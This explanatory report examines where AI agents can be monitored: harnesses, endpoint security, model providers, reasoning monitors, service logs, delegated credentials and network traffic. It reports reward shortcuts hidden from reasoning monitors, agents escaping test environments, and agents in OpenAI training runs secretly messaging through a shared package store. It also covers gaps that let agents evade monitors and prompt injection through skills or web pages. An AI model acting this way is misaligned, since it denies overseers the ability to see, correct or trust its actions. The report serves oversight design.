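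Defender also observes agents from the operating system. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) announced that Defender could find more than 20 kinds of local agent on Windows and Mac computers. Security teams can search for agents that approve their own actions, and compare an agent's activity with records of processes, files, connections and logins. They can also see which cloud resources an agent could reach through its user's account.

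Protection through hooks covers fewer agents. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) listed four in November, when the feature was still in beta: Claude Code, the command-line version of Codex, and the command-line and app versions of GitHub's Copilot. A company can turn on a separate setting that inspects network requests from agents without hooks, which could include home-made ones.

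Microsoft's documentation explains the mechanism but gives no figures for how many injections Defender catches or misses. The scans look for planted instructions, so they might find nothing in the text if our coding agent decided by itself to delete the failing test.

### Reviewing an action before it runs

OpenAI's auto-review feature for Codex judges proposed actions, whether or not anyone has planted instructions. It works with a sandbox that, by default, lets Codex read files, edit files in chosen folders and run local commands, but blocks network access. The user must approve anything beyond these limits.

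Frequent approval requests created risks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that some users turned off the sandbox or approved commands they did not understand. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command that began with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write.

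With auto-review turned on, the harness sends these requests to a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which includes the user's messages and the relevant tool calls and results but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can check other details without changing anything, then approves or denies the action and gives a reason.

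After a denial, the harness tells the main agent not to seek the same result by another route. The agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the volume with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

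| Outcome | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Without auto-review, users would have received 720 requests for approval instead of three. The high approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely blocks the agent, but it is weak evidence of safety because most of the requests were probably harmless.

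To test safety, the team mostly used synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings. It also denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but only 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. The team considers most of the additional misses too minor to block and says its researchers often agreed with the reviewer about them.

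Auto-review acts before any harm occurs, so it meets the timeliness standard for the actions it covers, but in the illustration it covered only 7.2% of actions. The reviewer would never receive the deletion of the failing test, because that would happen inside the workspace. Testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have referred to the user. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that case, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

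### Who can alter or switch off the records

Measured against the five standards, the harness and the operating system have different weaknesses.

| Standard | Inside the harness | In the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Prompts and tool calls, but not what a script does once it starts | Programs, files and connections on the machine, but not what happens on remote services |
| Independence | Weak if the agent can edit the log or the settings | Stronger, as long as the agent has no administrator rights |
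| Meaning | High if the firm records content, low with the default trace fields | Low unless someone matches the events to the task |
| Attribution | Separate identifiers for sessions and subagents | The chain of processes leads back to the agent, but the login is the user's |
| Timeliness | Hooks can stop a tool call before it runs | Simple rules can raise an alert as the event happens |

Independence is the hardest of these to achieve on the client side. The Codex setting that controls telemetry is in the user's home folder, outside the workspace, so the sandbox normally stops an agent from editing it without approval. Codex's "Full Access" mode removes that restriction, so an agent could turn off telemetry export for later sessions.

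A company that manages its employees' laptops can make this harder. Microsoft protects the Defender setting against unauthorised changes, and OpenAI lets organisations impose a review policy that overrides the user's own. These measures protect only the settings, and the harness still determines what reaches the monitor through a hook. If a developer installs a modified harness that doesn't pass some tool calls to the hook, the hook cannot inspect them, though the operating system's log would still contain their effects.

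Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine with restricted access. This keeps the agent away from the user's passwords and makes its activity easier to tell apart from the user's. The recorder can also then run outside the virtual machine, as in Garfinkel and Rosenblum's design. AgentSpy only partly follows that design, because its recording tools run inside the virtual machine and it copies the results out at the end.

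None of this restrains a person with administrator rights on their own computer, who can turn off the traces, remove the security software and run the agent without a sandbox. Someone who wants an agent to attack another company's systems has good reason to do so. Client-side records can therefore help a firm oversee its own agents, but the victim of such an attack could not count on those records existing.

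## Observation by the model provider

If an agent's model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can record each prompt and response even when a developer has turned off every log on their own laptop. Neither the agent nor its user can edit these records, so they are much harder to tamper with than client-side ones. However, they contain only what the harness sends and what the model returns.

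### What reaches the provider

The harness resends the history with every request, so the provider receives more of the session as it goes on. The request that leads to our coding agent's twentieth tool call contains the standing instructions, the list of tools, the developer's request, and the first nineteen calls with their results. The provider can therefore examine the whole trajectory so far from a single request, unless the harness has compacted the history.

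The tool results in that history are the harness's version of what happened on the laptop. A modified harness could report that the tests had passed when they had failed, and the provider would have no original to compare with the report. The provider can, however, check the model's earlier replies, which the harness also sends back. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a manual page for a service that gives companies records of their employees' sessions, describes such a check. If a supposed reply from Claude matches no response that Anthropic captured, the record labels it unverified.

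The provider also produces the model's output. For a reasoning model, this includes the reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working out what to do. Customers may receive only a summary of the trace, as Codex does, in which case only the provider can monitor the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which governance measures are feasible while a model is in use, describes OpenAI's decision to return only a summary as a deliberate safety choice. Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw trace.

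### Classifiers on single requests

The fastest method is a classifier that checks each prompt and response as it passes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that run on the inputs and outputs of its released models in real time and block prohibited work such as writing malware. OpenAI has systems that stop some dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach the model.

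A provider is well placed to block an action because the harness cannot run a tool call until the provider delivers it. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier for its own test environments that looks for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic deployed a similar classifier in some training environments, modified so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

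A classifier can use only the information in the request, so it may be unable to tell whether a request to test a login page for weaknesses comes from the site's owner or an attacker. Attackers can also divide a job into pieces that each look harmless, as happened in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. If the pieces are in separate sessions, the history in each request covers only one of them. A classifier built to find malware would also probably let our agent delete the failing test, since developers routinely delete tests.

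Providers also reduce safeguards for some users. Anthropic does this for cybersecurity evaluators and some early-access partners, because its classifiers would interfere with measuring what the models can do. These users' agents are the most likely to be probing other systems.

### Review of whole sessions

A slower monitor can read an entire transcript, during the session or afterwards. Google DeepMind (2026) measures this kind of monitoring by coverage (the share of traffic monitored), recall (the share of misbehaviour caught) and time to response. Coverage and time to response are easy to measure, but recall is much harder because nobody has a list of the cases the monitor missed.

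OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows how hard it is to measure what a monitor misses. IT Brief UK reported that the company monitored tens of millions of internal trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so both they and the monitor could miss a subtle case. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* quotes OpenAI's admission that it "can't confidently quantify false-negative rates" on open-ended traffic without dedicated tests.

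Stored transcripts let a provider look for problems that nobody had thought to check for when the agent ran. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, so a problem in the rest could have gone unnoticed. After the incidents, it ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations to look for escapes. In the runs inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used.

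People still have to act on the flags. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments then stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Comparison across accounts

A firm can read its own agents' transcripts, but only the provider can compare them with those of other customers. If twenty accounts send nearly identical prompts to write spam, each conversation may look like ordinary marketing, but the provider can detect the operation from the similarity between accounts.

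Comparing transcripts can also reveal trends that a reviewer could not find in a single one. After its agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI searched the reasoning from one of the responsible model's training runs for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply.

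All of those runs belonged to OpenAI. Doing the same with customers' sessions means pooling data from unrelated firms. It also works only within one provider, so if an operator splits a job across three companies' models, each company sees only part of the pattern.

### Reading the reasoning

An agent's reasoning can clarify the purpose of an ambiguous action. If our agent writes that it cannot fix the code and will delete the test so that the suite passes, the monitor does not have to infer why the test file disappeared.

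In August 2026, OpenAI described an expanded programme for monitoring the reasoning of its own agents. It now covers frontier models in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and in evaluations, as well as coding agents used inside the company. OpenAI's goal is to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors examine the available reasoning, the tool actions and the sequence of activity. They look for signs of:

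- deception, cheating and sabotage
- copying data out of the system
- getting around security controls or other safeguards
- destructive actions

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

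The pause rule is strict, since uncertainty leads to a stop. But the two periods can add up to an hour, and an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in that time. That is much too slow to prevent the upload of a password, though it could end a break-in that takes days. OpenAI says this system would have paged its staff more than a day before the July intrusion. These rules apply to OpenAI's research and internal use, so a customer whose agent misbehaves should not assume that OpenAI will call within half an hour.

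### How far reasoning traces can be relied on

A reasoning trace is text that a model generates, and it may leave out what determined the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answers to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, but the results show why a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

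An incomplete trace can still be useful to a monitor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish whether a trace is visible, whether it reflects the model's internal computation, and whether a monitor can use it to detect a particular behaviour. Their experiments with three openly available models found that these can come apart:

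- In a task about security flaws in code, the researchers found information inside the models that influenced their answers. A monitor with access to the correct answer still did no better than always guessing the more common result.
- In a task where a hint came from a supposed authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed. Seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

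A provider therefore has to test its monitor on the behaviour it wants to catch, because the monitor could miss that behaviour even if the traces are easy to read or seem faithful in some other test.

There is a good argument that traces are most reliable when the stakes are highest. A model can do only so much step-by-step work without writing it down, so a complicated attack should leave planning in the trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews evidence for this view. Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning, and Guan and colleagues found most current frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. The argument is much weaker for simple harms, such as uploading a file in response to a planted instruction, because they require almost no planning.

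The same review describes ways to lose this advantage. Under enough pressure, some models can hide a side task from a monitor. Models trained only on documents that describe a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the trace. Penalising bad reasoning can also teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning while it continues to cheat.

Google found evidence of a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Training in this run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, earning the reward without doing the task, much as our agent would by deleting the test. The share of these shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

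Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported an improvement. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The exact percentages come from one small run and may differ for other models.

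Companies can put such pressure on reasoning without noticing. Anthropic tries not to train on reasoning traces, but found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to do so. In April 2026, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, partly to fix this. Customers and outside researchers usually cannot check whether training has put pressure on a model's reasoning, so they depend on the provider to find out and tell them.

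Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. Cheng cites benchmark results in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. Google DeepMind expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more aware of oversight or learn to reason without visible text. For now, alarming reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning should count for little until someone has compared it with the agent's actions.

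### A worked case: the Compliance API for Claude Code

Most of these methods serve the provider's own staff, but Anthropic's Compliance API lets a customer's security team retrieve records from Anthropic. In August 2026, the company extended it to Claude Code sessions on users' own machines. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* explains that each record combines prompts, responses and tool activity with a verified user identity, so a firm would know whose account the agent used.

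Anthropic builds these transcripts from the requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the laptop. In the pull-request example, a reviewer would find the following:

| Part of the session | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| The developer's request | The text |
| The project's instruction file | The text, as an ordinary user message |
| The harness's system prompt (its standing instructions) | A marker that the text is not shown |
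| Claude's reasoning about the failed test | Nothing |
| File reads, edits and commands | Tool calls and text results, each cut to 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more |
| A connection that a test makes without printing anything | Nothing |
| A local hook that copies edited files to another server | Nothing, unless its output goes to Claude |
| Work the developer does with another company's model | Nothing |

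The customer's security team does not receive the reasoning, even though Anthropic's servers produced it. The team therefore has less information than the provider could use for its own monitoring, and less than a developer who has turned on the raw trace.

The instruction file complicates investigations of external steering. Anthropic notes that the content of a skill can also appear in the transcript with nothing to distinguish it from other user text. If an attacker has added a line to a skill, as in the AgentSpy test, a reviewer might think the developer typed it. The reviewer would need the file from the laptop to see where the line came from.

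The transcript also omits the definitions of the available tools and the settings for MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to outside services. It can show that Claude used a tool to search the firm's documents, but not which other tools were available or how they were configured. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) lists local hooks, configuration and activity with other companies' models as the main gaps, and argues that firms need software on the laptop to fill them. The article relies heavily on Token Security, which sells such software, but Anthropic's manual confirms that the transcripts do not record what happened on the device.

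The service does not return sessions in which Claude Code used a developer-platform key or ran through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. For the developer platform, it records logins and changes to settings but not conversations with the model, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*. A developer may therefore be able to hide a session from the firm just by switching to a personal key.

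The security team has to request new messages, which usually become available within minutes. That is soon enough to catch a bad pull request before a colleague merges it. The service cannot block anything, so stopping a harmful command requires another control.

### Outside the provider's reach

The provider receives nothing when a firm's agent uses a competitor's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Firms commonly use several models and could easily lose track of them. In a survey of 418 IT and security professionals commissioned by Token Security, 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high, yet 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, so at least half must have given both answers. Attackers who expect a provider to monitor them can choose an open-weight model to avoid this, so provider monitoring is likely to catch more careless attackers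 than careful ones.

Under zero data retention, the provider still receives each request and could run a classifier on it before discarding it. The classifier could even take earlier steps into account, since the request usually contains the session's whole history. But the provider cannot compare the session with those from other accounts, or go back to it when a victim reports a break-in a week later.

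The Compliance API does not list these sessions. If an investigator requests one by its identifier, the service returns the same "not found" response as for a session that never existed, has expired, or belongs to an organisation the investigator cannot access. A missing transcript is therefore no evidence that the agent was idle. Firms with such an agreement have to keep their own logs if they want to investigate later.

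### The privacy objection

Agents send providers source code, customer records, private messages and sometimes passwords. Many of the people whose data is in those files never chose to use an AI system. Under provider-wide review, the provider's staff or monitors may later search material that the provider needed for only a few seconds to produce a response. Keeping that material searchable also creates a valuable target for thieves. Anthropic warns that its transcripts do not mask credentials or personal data.

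The usual reply is that software does nearly all of the reading. OpenAI's internal figures partly support this, since 1,000 alerts among tens of millions of trajectories is fewer than one in 10,000, and staff would have had no reason to open the others. But customers' traffic is more varied, and a provider that wanted to miss fewer attacks would have to accept more false alarms, so its staff would read more innocent people's conversations.

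Another reply is to give customers control over storage. Besides offering zero retention, Anthropic lets customers set their own retention period or encrypt their session transcripts with a key they manage. While a customer's key is disabled, the Compliance API cannot return the content. This protects the customer's secrets, but the customer could also use it to withhold evidence about its own agent.

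Aggregate analysis offers a way to study usage without having staff read individual conversations. Anthropic described a system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic.
2. The system groups conversations with similar features.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details.
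4. The system drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and analysts browse the rest.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although the individual conversations did not look like violations. This partly answers the privacy objection, because analysts can notice a pattern before anyone opens a conversation. Software still has to process every conversation, and someone has to identify the accounts before the company can suspend them.

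The minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare events. If an outsider steers one firm's agent into uploading one file, that session will probably be grouped with a large amount of ordinary coding work or end up in a group too small to be shown. Finding it would take a monitor that reads the session itself.

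## Observation at the tools and services an agent uses

A modified harness can give the provider false information about what an agent's actions did, but the service that carried out an action has its own record. A code host, database or payment system normally logs each request with the time, the account that made it and the outcome. If the harness falsely reported that an upload to GitHub had failed, GitHub's log would still contain the upload.

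### A record of effects

A payment system's log records the payments an agent made, including the details that make them harmless or harmful, while a transcript can contain plans the agent never carried out and claims about work it never did. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that a rule letting an agent reach a payment service does not limit which payments it makes. The service has to read the amount and recipient in each request anyway, so it can hold a large payment until a person confirms it.

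The log is also usually out of the agent's reach, as GitHub's is. This protection is lost when the tool runs on the laptop, as the test runner does, or when the agent takes over the service. In June 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations gained administrator rights over an internal service that supplies software packages. They could then run commands on the service itself, which put its records within their reach.

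The service's owner could falsify the log too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, warns that a tool may not behave as its description says. A tool described as saving a draft e-mail might send it, and its log might still record only a saved draft. A service's log is therefore better evidence of what the agent requested than of what the service did.

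Each service also records only its own part of a task. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes an agent that a user asks to summarise quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales file, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay, and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. Neither the chat service nor the service that holds the pay table has a record of both the post and the opening of the table.

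### What the service has to be told

Surapani and colleagues list seven kinds of information that an audit log should capture. The table applies them to the moment when our coding agent opens its pull request on GitHub.

| Field | In the example | Can the service know it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The developer wants the failing test fixed | No. The pull request may give a purpose, but the agent wrote it |
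| Authority and its scope | The agent may change this project, for this task only | Partly. The service knows the account's permissions, but not narrower limits in the developer's request |
| Inputs | The branch, title and changed files | Yes |
| Outputs | The confirmation and the pull request's number | Yes, but not how the agent used them afterwards |
| Chain of delegation | The developer asked the main agent, which asked a subagent | No, unless the credential carries the chain |
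| Policy decision | GitHub accepted the request, and a reviewer in the harness had approved it | Only its own decision |
| Provenance | The error message or web page that led to the change | No |

*Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends recording each tool call with its name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. A service can supply all of these for its own part of the work. The fields missing from a service's record mostly explain why the agent acted and for whom, and that information has to come from the agent's side.

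Information from the agent's side is less reliable. An agent that an outsider has steered may still give its purpose as "fix the failing test". Mishra and Sharad therefore separate fields that a trusted component has verified, such as the account, from labels that the agent supplied, which they treat as hints. When nothing ties an action to a task, they would mark the action "unbound" or "unknown" rather than leave the field empty, because an empty field could also mean that data went missing.

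Telling the service more also reduces privacy. A firm may not want an outside company to learn that its agent is collecting documents for a lawsuit. Surapani and colleagues list how much of the delegation chain to reveal to a service as an unresolved problem. The firm could send only a reference number and keep the explanation in its own records.

### Ten agents, one credential

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service which account is making a request. Suppose a firm runs ten agents that share one credential for its customer database. Overnight, the database logs 4,000 queries under the same account, including one that copies the entire customer list. The log shows what the query copied and when, but not which agent ran it or who that agent was working for.

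Studying the log more closely may not help. Mishra and Sharad prove that if no field ties events to delegations (grants of authority from a person or service to an agent), the same log fits more than one way of assigning events to delegations. In the database example, any of the ten agents could have made any query, so six queries have a million possible assignments. Timing and network addresses may make some of these more likely, but they are circumstantial evidence.

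The same problem arises with a single agent that has several tasks. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary and writes a report. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, grouping them by service gives two, and grouping them by trace gives five. Each answer fits the log. (Another example in the paper, with six events, does not work, because its two groupings pick out the same three events. The general argument does not need it.)

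A trace may not connect all the operations in a task, because some can lack a parent-child link between them. Mishra and Sharad simulated three workflows. The median delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces in one workflow and 55 in another, but stayed in one piece in the third. They chose the settings, including how many events lacked trace identifiers, so the results show how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

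A shared account also makes unusual behaviour harder to notice. If one agent handles invoices and another exports reports, both activities appear under the account every day, so an export by the invoice agent looks normal. The firm also cannot cut off one agent by cancelling the credential, because that stops all ten.

Such arrangements are common, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). In its survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. Some 68% could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

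In another survey, published on Business Wire, 28% of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions to "a human or system" in all their environments. Surapani and colleagues cite this as the share that can trace actions to a human sponsor, but that share may be lower because tracing an action to a system also counted.

### Separate identities and delegated credentials

The firm could give each agent its own account. The database log would then show that agent 7 copied the customer list, and the firm could cancel that agent's access without stopping the other nine. But if agent 7 works for several people, the log wouldn't show which of them gave it the task. If the agent used a developer's login instead, the log would identify the developer but not the agent.

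A delegated credential identifies both the agent and the person. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, explain how this can work with signed tokens. For agent 7, the process could be:

1. The developer logs in and approves a set of permissions for the agent.
2. The firm's identity server issues a token that names the developer as the source of the authority. A field called `act`, for "actor", names agent 7.
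3. The agent sends the token with its request.
4. The database, or a checkpoint in front of it, verifies the token, decides whether to allow the request, and logs both names.

Subagents make the chain longer. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, requires each log entry to list every party in the chain and the authority they all share. If the developer may read, write and delete, the main agent may read and write, and the subagent may read and publish, they share only the authority to read. The entry also identifies which agent chose the action and which made the call, a distinction that is lost if the log records only "the agent decided".

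Sometimes the tool is itself an agent, and it should then keep records just as a database should. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that the receiving agent log the caller's verified identity, the task, the permissions, the outcome, and a link to the caller's own task.

Delegated credentials still leave gaps. Permissions are often coarse, and Surapani and colleagues note that one such as `email.send` does not specify a recipient or a purpose. An agent may also reach a service through an MCP server, which then has to log in to the service separately. South and colleagues found that this second login often relied on custom solutions. If the MCP server uses one credential for all agents, the service again logs their activity under a single user, even though each agent identified itself to the MCP server.

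These credentials work best inside one company, where a single identity system can confirm every agent's identity. An outside service cannot check what is running on the company's machines, so it has to trust the company's identity system or find another basis for trust. South and colleagues describe several competing designs for this.

Even a perfect chain shows only whose authority the agent used, not whose wishes it followed. If hidden text on a web page leads agent 7 to copy the customer list, the database will correctly log agent 7 and the developer whose authority it used, even though the developer never wanted the list copied.

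### Shared services as message boards

Agents that can write to the same service can use it to communicate, even if nobody built it for that. On May 12, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run could not reach a file it needed. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes, and over time they used the store as a message board. They could post messages without exploiting any vulnerability, using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages.

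Staff noticed parts of this. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the board. On June 27, responders investigating an alert about network scanning found agents exchanging messages through the store, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. A week later, heavy traffic made the store unavailable. OpenAI took it offline and removed the shared credential from new research workloads, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the importance of the messages.

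On July 8, agents started a new board by writing messages in folder names. According to Greenblatt's (2026) report on an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents working in separate sandboxes used the board between July 7 and 13.

The people who run a package store usually check its logs for failed downloads, harmful packages and lack of space. A new folder is a routine event, even if its name is a sentence. A typical log might contain only the names and sizes of the files that held notes. The messages on the July board were folder names, so any log of new folders would have contained them, but someone would have had to read the names as language. The alerts that reached OpenAI's staff in June and early July were about network scanning and an outage.

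Sharing one account among all agents further hides their communication, because a note from one agent to another looks like one user saving a file and opening it later. With separate accounts, the log would show agents from unrelated runs opening the same file, and that the file is not a software package. A program could search for that pattern without interpreting the note.

An agent's message would not stand out in a wiki or a ticket system (where staff record faults and requests), because both are full of ordinary text. People mostly read the pages and tickets that concern their own work. OpenAI's account does not cover either kind of service, so the risk there is an inference from the package store.

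Agents can open a communication channel through shared infrastructure without intending to. OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes wrote notes there as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents came across the notes, concluded that they were not alone, and began to collaborate. A firm whose agents keep working notes in a common wiki plausibly creates similar conditions. An instruction planted in one agent's notes could then steer every agent that reads them.

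Restricting access is probably more reliable than searching the logs for conversation between agents. For example, an agent that only installs packages does not need permission to upload anything. But restricting access may not close every channel, because some stores keep a copy of whatever a user requests, so a request alone can leave a trace that other agents can find.

### Why services keep logs

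One objection to relying on services is that they have little reason to help a firm investigate its own agent. Storing logs costs money, and detailed logs contain personal data that the service then has to protect.

Services already keep logs to protect themselves. Payment companies need records to settle disputes, and code hosts need them to find stolen accounts. Chan and colleagues say that tool providers can also study their logs to learn how to prevent abuse. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in to its systems four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be involved.

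A service that keeps logs to protect itself will record only some of what a firm would want. GitHub has good reason to record which account uploaded a change, but little reason to find out whether a test deleted in that change mattered. A firm can expect an established service to keep an accurate record of requests and results, but the firm itself will usually have to supply the purpose of those requests and the chain of delegation behind them.

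Chan and colleagues suggest that services refuse agents that lack an identifier, or accept only those from trusted deployers. If a bank adopted such a rule, deployers would have a strong reason to fill in the missing fields in their agents' identifiers. But the rule could also push people towards a few approved deployers, which might log far more about their users than the bank needs.

An agent can also avoid the rule by using the bank's website as a person would. In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected many developers to prefer interfaces built for software because they are more convenient. This expectation is less reassuring now that agents can operate a browser, and South and colleagues warn that such agents bypass the access controls built into those interfaces. The bank's log would then show what looks like a customer's visit. For high-risk actions, the bank could require proof that a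 human is present, but Chan and colleagues note that an agent might forge or steal identity documents.

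## Observation on the network and at gateways

An agent that uses a bank's website as a person would may go unnoticed in the bank's log, but its requests still have to cross a network. A firm can monitor them there by passively recording the traffic or by routing it through a gateway that receives each request and sends it on. A passive observer usually can't read the contents of a request or stop it. A gateway can do both, but only for requests that reach it.

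### What encryption leaves visible

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides our coding agent's prompts and the model's replies, but not the addresses, which the network needs to deliver the data. An observer can also record the time, size and direction of each packet of data.

The addresses an agent contacts can be enough to reveal its task. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, gives the example of an agent that looks up a sanctions-screening service and then contacts services for payments and contract review. An observer could guess that someone is preparing a cross-border deal. That observer may be an outside company. Dangol traced 1,424 tool servers in a public registry and found that Cloudflare, Amazon and Google fronted 75% of them. Each company can record who contacts the servers behind it, but not the rest of an agent's traffic.

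The sizes of encrypted packets and the gaps between them can reveal something about their contents. An encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant, and most providers stream replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as the model produces it.

### The Whisper Leak study

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether these patterns reveal the topic of a question. The two Microsoft researchers worked in three steps:

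1. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site.
2. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted pieces of each reply and the gaps between them.
3. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions, and tested them on 20 versions that they had kept out of the training data.

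The researchers scored the classifiers on a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of target conversations found). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives the threshold as 98%, but its table shows only 13 models reaching 98%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models.

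In real traffic, the target topic would be much rarer. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find up to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection is much weaker evidence than the test scores. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 background questions could have an actual false-alarm rate of about one in 4,000. It would then raise two or three false alarms in every 10,000 conversations, only one of which is a real target. Microsoft's own summary, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that the amount and variety of the test data limit these estimates.

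The study shows that encrypted traffic can reveal a topic under controlled conditions. It covered one topic and single questions to a model, so it does not show how well the method would work on an agent's long session.

Providers have also begun to hide the signal. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a reply, and Mistral and xAI have deployed protections. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, the random text reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk practical. These measures protect users from eavesdroppers, but they also leave less signal for a firm that wants to monitor its agents the same way.

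### Recognising what an agent is doing

Agents produce distinctive patterns in network traffic because they alternate between calling the model and using tools. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* found that encrypted traffic can reveal which agent someone is using and hint at their occupation.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, used packet sizes, directions and timing to identify:

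- which of ten models had answered, with 97.7% accuracy
- which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, with 76.7% accuracy
- which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy

The observer in these tests had a complete list of the possible categories and labelled examples of each, and knew when every interaction started and ended. On an office network, much of the traffic would fit none of the categories.

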